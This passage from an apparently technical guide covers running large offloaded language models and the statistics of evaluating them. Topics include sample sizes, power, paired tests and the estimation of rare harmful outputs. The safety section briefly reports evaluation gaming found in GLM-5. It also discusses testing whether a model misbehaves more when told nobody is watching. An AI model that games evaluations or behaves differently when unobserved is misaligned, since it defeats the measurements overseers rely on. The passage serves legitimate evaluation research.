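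At these prices, the faster systems hardly count as small hardware. The $16,100 for 1,152 GB of memory would pay for about 340 hours on sixteen rented H100s, which can hold the whole model, if each cost $3 an hour. Buying makes sense for a group that will use the machine most days, already owns a server with enough memory, or can't send its data elsewhere.

Pulsar's developer avoids the cost by using a desktop with 30 GB of CPU memory and two 16 GB GPUs. By the developer's own measurements, it ran a 211 GB version of GLM-5.2 at 2.7 tokens per second. Tom's Hardware's *The lowest priced RAM in 2026* (2026) lists 32 GB kits from $430. At that price, the desktop's memory costs about a fortieth as much as that of Wang and colleagues' machine. The desktop runs about an eighth as fast, though its weights are much more compressed.

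### Reading long traces and running single agents

The table shows what these speeds mean for one answer at a time, assuming that the speed stays constant.

| Engine and model | Tokens per second | 512-token answer | 10,000-token reasoning trace | Traces per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, FP8 | 21.5 | 24 seconds | 8 minutes | 186 |
| KTransformers, DeepSeek-V3, bf16 | 5.87 | 87 seconds | 28 minutes | 51 |
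| Pulsar, GLM-5.2, 434 GB file | 1.13 | 8 minutes | 2.5 hours | 10 |
| Pulsar, Kimi K3, 635 GB file | 0.70 | 12 minutes | 4 hours | 6 |

Generation slows in very long texts because attention has more earlier tokens to process. Wang and colleagues' FP8 engine slowed only to about 20 tokens per second at 32,000 tokens, but their INT4 version fell from 28 tokens per second to 19 at 128,000 tokens.

The KV cache also grows with the text, which leaves less GPU memory for the weights. Some engines reserve cache space in advance for the longest text the user allows. In *Norn*, Sugiura and Matsutani (2026) found that raising this limit from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens made decoding 18.7 times slower with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, a model without experts, even though the text was the same length. Norn avoids this by moving weights off the GPU only as the cache grows. With other engines, a researcher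 should set the limit no higher than the study needs. DeepSeek's cache is much smaller, at about 0.7 GB for 10,000 tokens.

Running one agent task at a time also becomes practical with the experts in CPU memory. Wang and colleagues' engine could write the 10,000 tokens of the previous section's 40-step agent in about eight minutes, instead of six weeks at FlexGen's pace. If every command returned 2,000 tokens of output, reading it at KTransformers' peak rate of about 500 tokens per second would add less than three minutes. Login sessions and network connections should stay open that long. With Kimi K3 on an SSD, writing the tokens would take four hours, and reading the outputs at the speed of Morishige's short prompt would take another day and a half.

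### Getting activations out of these engines

Chen and colleagues mention examining a model's internals as one reason people run KTransformers locally, but they give no example of anyone reading activations with it. Reading activations should be possible, because KTransformers loads the model through Hugging Face's standard library and replaces some of its modules with faster ones, according to a short configuration file. A researcher can therefore attach hooks to read a layer's output, as with any PyTorch model. The outputs of individual experts are harder to get, because the same C++ code computes them all together.

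Python code in a hook runs while the engine records the CUDA graph, but on later tokens only the recorded GPU operations run. A hook that appends activations to a Python list would probably stop collecting after the recording. Adding a fixed steering vector is a GPU operation, so it should keep working for every token. There seems to be no published test of either, so a researcher should first check that steering with a large vector changes the output on every token.

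The other engines are less convenient. The version of KTransformers inside SGLang answers requests through an interface designed for text. Pulsar is written in Rust and CUDA, so it has no PyTorch model to attach hooks to. Wang and colleagues don't discuss access to activations.

For most studies, it is easier to generate the answers with the fast engine and then collect the activations in a separate layer-by-layer run, as with answers bought through an API. The 186 traces from a day on Wang and colleagues' machine total 1.9 million tokens. Collecting their activations from DeepSeek-V3 takes one pass over the weights, which lasts between half an hour and a little over an hour.

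## Benchmark scores and rare behaviours measured with small samples

Slow generation limits how many answers a researcher can collect, and a small sample can hide a real difference between two models or suggest one that doesn't exist. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) measured how offloading affects speed and scores. Their University of Oxford study ran 86 models, nearly all entirely in GPU memory, but offloaded two that were too large for a single GPU.

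### Two Qwen models on one GH200

The test machine was a GH200 with 96 GB of GPU memory and 480 GB of CPU memory. In FP8, Qwen3.5-122B takes up 118 GiB and Qwen3.5-397B takes up 378 GiB. The inference server, vLLM, kept 57% of the smaller model's weights and 91% of the larger one's in CPU memory and copied them to the GPU as needed.

Yang and Armour compared both models with a trend line through seven smaller models that fit in the same GPU's memory. The line accounts for active parameters (the weights each token uses). The offloaded models produced 4% to 22% of the predicted tokens per second, and their benchmark runs took 7 to 19 times as long. Energy per token increased less, by a factor of 1.8 to 7.2, because the GPU drew only 200 to 250 watts while it waited for weights, compared with 290 to 700 watts for the models that fit.

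The server worked on 14 to 131 answers at once, so Yang and Armour estimate that each decode step used 27 to 97% of the experts and that the link carried 180 to 330 GiB of weights per second. A GH200's link is about seven times as fast as a sixteen-lane PCIe 5.0 link, but transferring the weights still seems to have been the bottleneck.

The slowdown from offloading is similar to the slowdown from leaving a large server mostly idle. On eight H100s without offloading, seven model configurations produced 11 times fewer tokens per second on average when answering one request at a time than at full load.

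Offloading changed the scores much less than the speed. Yang and Armour ran 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 175 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and the 30 problems of AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. Scores with offloading were within 1.2 points of the same models' scores on the eight-GPU server for the first two benchmarks, and within 6 points for AIME.

### Whether six points is noise

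A benchmark score is an average over a sample of questions, and its standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample to another. For a score *p* on *n* questions with one attempt each, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 80% correct on 30 questions, that is about 7 percentage points, so a 6-point difference between two such scores could easily be due to chance.

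Yang and Armour reduced this noise by having each model attempt every AIME problem four times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how much such repetition helps. A score varies partly because the benchmark happened to include some questions and not others, and partly because a model that samples its words can get the same question right once and wrong the next time. The variance of the score is

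(variance between questions + variance between attempts / *K*) / *n*

where *K* is the number of attempts per question. Repeated attempts shrink only the second part. In Miller's example, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance between attempts is 1/6. The table applies his example to 30 problems.

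| Attempts per problem | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the difference between two runs of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 points | 10.5 points |
| 2 | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 4 | 6.5 points | 5.3 points |
| 10 | 5.8 points | 3.3 points |
| Unlimited | 5.3 points | 0 |

The last column is the one relevant to offloading, because both machines ran the same model on the same problems. If offloading changes nothing, the scores differ only by chance variation between attempts. With four attempts, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points. A 6-point gap is about seven answers out of 120, and it is the larger of the gaps for two models, so chance alone could easily produce it.

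The same calculation shows that the AIME comparison would have missed a true ten-point loss from offloading about half the time. The MMLU-Pro result is more informative. Its 1,000 questions give a standard error of at most 2.2 points, so the observed gap of 1.2 points rules out a true loss of more than about 5 or 6 points. Detecting a one-point loss this way would take many thousands of questions. Comparing logits on fixed text detects much smaller errors in a single pass.

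Pooling many models also narrows the uncertainty. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of runs that differed only in weight format, FP8 or bf16, using the average score over all seven benchmarks. FP8 changed the score by −0.16 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.37 to +0.05. This is good evidence for people with limited memory that a developer's published FP8 weights won't noticeably lower a model's scores.

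An offloaded model can make several attempts at a question in the same batch without extra passes over the weights. But another attempt at the same question reduces only the variance from sampling answers, while a new question also reduces the variance from the choice of questions. For a fixed number of answers, it is therefore better to ask more questions once each. Repeated attempts are useful when a benchmark runs out of questions, as AIME does.

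Miller advises against using greedy decoding to remove the randomness of sampling. In his true-or-false example, greedy decoding turns a question the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right, and a 40% question into one it always gets wrong. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Greedy decoding can also shift the average score. In another of his examples, it raises the score from 67% to 75% with no change in the model.

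### How many questions a comparison needs

Before starting a slow run, a researcher can calculate whether it is likely to answer the question. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power with a test at the 5% significance level, which reports a difference 5% of the time when none exists. For two models that answer separate sets of questions, the number each one needs is

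*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true scores. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power.

If the scores are 70% and 75%, the bracket is 0.21 + 0.1875 = 0.3975, and dividing by 0.05² gives 159. Each model therefore needs about 1,250 questions. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many questions.

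If a researcher can run only 100 questions per model, the formula can be used to find the smallest gap they can reliably detect. With scores around 70%, that gap is about 18 points, for example 61% versus 79%. Few changes to a prompt or a model have effects that large.

Most comparisons can do better by giving both models the same questions. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference between their scores. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong do. If *d* is the share of such questions, then approximately

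*n* = 7.85 × *d* / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Suppose only the 75% model is right on 10% of questions and only the 70% model is right on another 5%. Then *d* is 15% and 470 questions are enough, so the researcher needs 940 answers in total instead of 2,500. The table shows how long one model would take to generate 2,000-token answers at 21.5 and 4.68 tokens per second, speeds that engines with experts in CPU memory have reached when generating one answer at a time.

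| Questions per model | Gap it can detect | At 21.5 tokens per second | At 4.68 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, different for each model | 18 points | 2.6 hours | 12 hours |
| 470, the same for both | 5 points | 12 hours | 2.3 days |
| 1,250, different for each model | 5 points | 32 hours | 6.2 days |

Running time depends as much on the length of the answers as on the number of questions. FlexGen finished its HELM tasks in under a day mainly because no answer was longer than 64 tokens.

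In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that, across 40 comparisons on real data between models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, a paired test reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 relative to the unpaired formula. The factor ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 and was largest when the two models succeeded on similar questions. Pairing should therefore work especially well for comparing a model with a steered or patched version of itself.

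Many published rankings depend on score gaps too small for their benchmarks to confirm. In 11 of Kotawala's 40 comparisons, the benchmark had too few questions to detect the observed gap with 80% power. This was true of all seven gaps of 2 points or less and none of the 23 gaps above 5 points. Researchers who offload usually run far fewer questions than these benchmarks contain, so they can expect to confirm only large effects.

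It is easy to underestimate the sample needed when using standard software. Common tools such as G\*Power and R's pwr package return the number of questions per model for an unpaired test. Multiplying that figure by one minus the correlation between the two models' answers can give too few questions, though the adjustment seems natural. In Kotawala's example, it gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028, and a study with 515 would have only about a 50% chance of finding the effect.

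### Questions that resemble each other

These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but benchmarks often contain groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage or the same problem in ten languages. Miller found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error of one Anthropic model's score on DROP, a reading test.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. Kotawala looked at the ten best models on the full MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, and 432 independent questions would have been enough to separate them. But the gap came mostly from a few subjects. After a correction for this, the requirement rose to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark has. The correction multiplies the sample by

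1 + (questions per group − 1) × correlation within a group

With about 859 questions per subject, a correlation of only 0.036 between questions in the same subject multiplies the number of questions needed by more than 30. Fourteen subjects are a small sample, however many questions each contains. When only a limited number of questions can be run, spreading them over many topics is therefore better than asking many about a few.

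### Behavior that appears once in a hundred answers

Safety researchers often want to know whether a model ever does something, such as lying about its actions or helping with a harmful request. If the behavior occurs in a fraction *p* of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a behavior that occurs in 1% of answers, this chance reaches 95% at about 300 answers. Generating 300 answers of 2,000 tokens each takes about 8 hours at 21.5 tokens per second and 36 hours at 4.68 tokens per second.

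Seeing the behavior once doesn't show how common it is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability. If 3 of 300 answers show the behavior, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.2% to 2.9%. Measuring a 1% rate to within about 0.4 percentage points takes roughly 2,500 answers, or almost three days at the faster speed.

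Comparing two rates is even harder. By the unpaired formula, a researcher testing whether telling the model that nobody is watching raises the rate from 1% to 2% needs about 2,300 answers for each version of the prompt. Generating them all would take five days.

Testing more prompts, conditions or models multiplies the time again. The table uses a target of a 95% chance of seeing a 1% behavior in every combination.

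| Design | Answers of 2,000 tokens | At 21.5 tokens per second | At 4.68 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 300 | 8 hours | 36 hours |
| 20 prompts | 6,000 | 6.5 days | 30 days |
| 20 prompts, 2 conditions | 12,000 | 13 days | 2 months |
| 20 prompts, 2 conditions, 3 models | 36,000 | 39 days | 6 months |

Running six answers at once on the faster engine raised throughput by 61%, which would cut these times by about 40%. The last design would then take 24 days instead of 39, which is still too long for most projects.

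A researcher who needs only the average rate over a type of prompt can collect far fewer answers. If the average is 1%, 300 different prompts with one answer each have the same 95% chance of revealing the behavior as 300 answers to one prompt with a 1% rate. Using many prompts also helps find behavior that only a few prompts trigger. If one prompt in a hundred always triggers it, a researcher who tests 20 prompts will miss it 82% of the time, no matter how many answers they collect from each. With one answer per prompt, however, the researcher can't estimate the rate for any particular prompt.

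### Rates below one in a thousand

When a behaviour's probability is much smaller than 1/*n*, a sample of *n* almost always contains no cases, so direct sampling can't distinguish one such probability from another (*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, 2024).

Rare behaviour can still matter for a widely used model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests with no tricks to get around their safety training. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. In 10,000 attempts at each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 1.6% and 64%.

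That test required over three million answers per model. At 2,000 tokens each and 21.5 tokens per second, it would take about nine years. Angell and colleagues propose importance sampling as a substitute. They make the model more likely to misbehave by adding a steering vector to its activations, generate answers from this unsafe version, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

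estimated rate = average of [*p*(answer) / *q*(answer)] × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

Here *p* is the original model's probability of writing the answer and *q* is the steered model's. If steering makes a harmful answer 100 times as likely, that answer counts as a hundredth of a case. In the benchmarks tested, this method matched direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and about 500 answers were enough to estimate rates around one in 10,000.

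The saving would be smaller for an offloaded model. The best version of the method mixes the probabilities of the steered and original models at every token, so the engine has to run two sequences for each answer. Both use the same weights and can share a batch, but with experts in CPU memory the second would nearly double the work. All five models that Angell and colleagues tested fit on one GPU. Even with 500 answers per request, the 313 requests would take over five months at 21.5 tokens per second, so the method suits a handful of prompts.

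Importance sampling can also be far off. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with about 1,000 answers per run in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. For a request about illegal goods, direct sampling gave a harmful rate of 0.25%, while importance sampling gave 0.57%. Liu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and the direct-sampling rate is uncertain by about a fifth because it rests on only about 25 harmful answers. But that uncertainty can't explain an estimate more than twice as high.

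Their own method generates many answers in parallel and periodically compares the unfinished texts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial answers look like they might turn harmful. The program replaces them with 500 copies and keeps only 500 of the 990 others. It then adjusts how much each answer counts, so that the risky group still makes up 1% of the total. More of the remaining computation goes to the risky answers, but the estimate is still correct on average. The program estimates risk from the model's activations at first, and later from a classifier that reads the text.

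This suits large batches on an offloaded model, because all the answers advance together and regrouping them requires no extra passes. But the gains are modest. For an event with a probability of about one in 80,000 on a tiny story-writing model, the best setting was 2.16 times as efficient as direct sampling, and a poor one was less efficient. Liu and colleagues' best average was within a few percent of the reference, but it combined 40 runs of over 14,000 answers each. The spread between single runs was larger than the probability itself.

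If the researcher later broadens the definition of harmful behavior, the same weighted answers still give a correct estimate, with no need to generate more text. Importance sampling can fail in this case because its steered model rarely writes the newly included kinds of answer. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity, importance sampling underestimated the new rate by 58%, while the weighted answers were off by 1 to 14%.

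Another approach takes less compute because it calculates probabilities without generating any text. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write one harmful answer in advance and compute the probability that the model would produce it after each of several hundred prompts. They take the ten highest probabilities, fit a line to them on a transformed scale, and extend it to estimate the highest probability among many more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value.

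With layer-by-layer loading, scoring 900 short prompts on DeepSeek-V3 takes one pass of 20 to 25 minutes, which can measure probabilities far too small to find by sampling. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge that one fixed sentence may poorly represent all the ways a model could give harmful help. The forecast also depends heavily on which ten prompts happen to score highest, and its average error across all their test settings was about a factor of 50. The forecast is therefore more useful for ranking prompts or models by risk than for stating a rate.

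### Scoring answers without generating them

The same calculation can produce benchmark scores. In log-probability scoring, the researcher supplies the possible answers and the program computes the probability the model assigns to each one. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so programs add their logarithms. All the text is known before the run, so an offloaded model can process every question and option in one pass.

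Log-probability scoring of 1,000 four-option questions takes between 24 and 40 minutes on DeepSeek-V3, at 200 tokens per sequence. Generating 2,000-token answers to the same questions would take 26 hours at 21.5 tokens per second. Log-probability scoring also removes the randomness of sampling, because the researcher records the probability of the correct option instead of marking one sampled answer right or wrong. In Miller's example, this reduces the variance of the score by two-thirds, as much as averaging over an unlimited number of sampled answers would. He calculates that detecting a 3-point gap between two models scored this way takes 969 shared questions, if the models' question scores have a correlation of 0.5.

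However, the method may not measure the same ability. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) converted four generation benchmarks into two kinds of fixed-answer test, one that offered several options and one that measured only the probability of the correct answer. They tested eight models at several points during training and checked how closely the scores correlated with the original generation scores.

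| Benchmark | Several options | Correct answer only |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Factual questions (TriviaQA) | 0.87 | −0.58 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.86 | −0.19 |

Multiple-choice versions of the tests gave scores that tracked the originals well and ran over 35 times as fast on average. The probability of the correct answer alone was often useless, partly because it ignores wrong answers that the model rates as more probable. The wrong options were easy to write because answers taken from other questions worked about as well as plausible wrong answers.

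These results come from base models of up to 7 billion parameters that were still in training, when scores change a lot, so they don't show that the method can distinguish two finished models whose scores differ by a few points. A model that needs to reason in writing will also do worse when it has to choose an answer immediately. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), models can often answer popular multiple-choice questions without seeing the question, so a high score may partly reflect clues in the options. Scoring the options with the questions removed tests for this and takes little compute.

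Behavioral studies can use log-probabilities when a single word expresses the model's choice, such as whether it agrees to a request, but not to study what it does over a long task.

### Shorter answers and fewer questions

Limiting the length of answers is a riskier way to save time, because a tight limit can lower scores and reverse comparisons between models. Yang and Armour reran four reasoning configurations with limits above their usual 32,000 tokens, and scores on AIME 2026 rose by 7 to 25 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked last of the four at the usual limit and first at the highest.

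Turning off a model's reasoning mode shortens its answers without cutting them off. In 44 pairs of runs, reasoning raised the average score by a median of 4.5 points and used about 3.7 times as much energy. Turning it off may be good enough for a study of knowledge or instruction following, but not for a study of the reasoning itself.

Another option is to run a random subset of a benchmark. This gives a fair estimate of the full score, but smaller subsets have less power to distinguish between models. Kotawala found that, ignoring the subject groups, even all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions were too few to reliably distinguish four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten. With 1,000 questions, this would rise to seven pairs.

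Selecting questions deliberately can reduce the sample needed. Suppose earlier results show that half of a benchmark's questions are so easy that both models will get them right. Removing those questions doubles both the share on which the models disagree and the gap between their scores. In the example of a 5-point gap, this cuts the sample from 470 to about 235. However, the prediction comes from other models' results and may not hold for the two being compared. Hangya and colleagues warn that a reduced benchmark can leave out the questions that would expose a model's weaknesses. Some selection methods also need question-by-question results from many models, and Kotawala notes that existing methods aim to estimate a single model's score accurately, not to detect a difference between two.

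With an ordinary test, checking the results as they come in and stopping once the difference looks clear produces too many false findings, because each check is another chance for noise to cross the threshold. Some tests stay valid under constant checking, but their stricter threshold raised the required number of questions on MMLU-Pro by a factor of 2.15. Stopping early with these tests therefore saves time only when the effect is much larger than the researcher planned for.

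### Trying ideas on a small model first

Testing many ideas on the large model requires many more answers, partly because each additional test raises the standard of evidence. If a researcher tests 20 versions of a prompt, on average one will look significant at the 5% level by chance, even if none has a real effect. The simplest correction divides the significance level by 20, so each version needs 1.9 times as many answers. Together, the 20 versions need 38 times as many answers as a single version tested alone.

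A model that fits in GPU memory can do most of this work. The researcher uses it to fix bugs, choose the wording, check the grading and discard versions that have no effect. The researcher then runs only one or two comparisons, written down in advance, on the large model. Results from the small model don't count as evidence about the large one, so they don't require a stricter significance threshold for the large model's comparisons.

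The small model should probably come from the same family as the large one. In Yang and Armour's 44 pairs, Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points from reasoning, while Alibaba's Qwen models lost 0.7. The benefit didn't differ detectably between the three hardware platforms, which each ran models of a different size. The family difference is partly an artifact, because some of the Qwen losses came from answers that hit the length limit. It still suggests that a smaller Qwen is a better guide to a large Qwen than a large Nemotron is.

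A small model may not show the behavior. Researchers found signs of evaluation gaming in GLM-5, for example, but not in smaller models. In such cases, screening prompts on the small model would discard the ones that matter, so it is worth keeping a few that should elicit the behavior in theory, even if they fail the screening.

The best prompt in a screening test also usually looks better than it is, because its score is partly luck. If it raised the small model's score by 10 points but the true effect on the large model is 5, a study planned for 10 points will have a quarter of the answers it needs. With paired questions and 15% disagreement, that means about 120 answers per condition instead of 470, and roughly a 30% chance of detecting the effect. Rerunning the prompt on fresh questions with the small model before the long run gives a fairer estimate of its effect.
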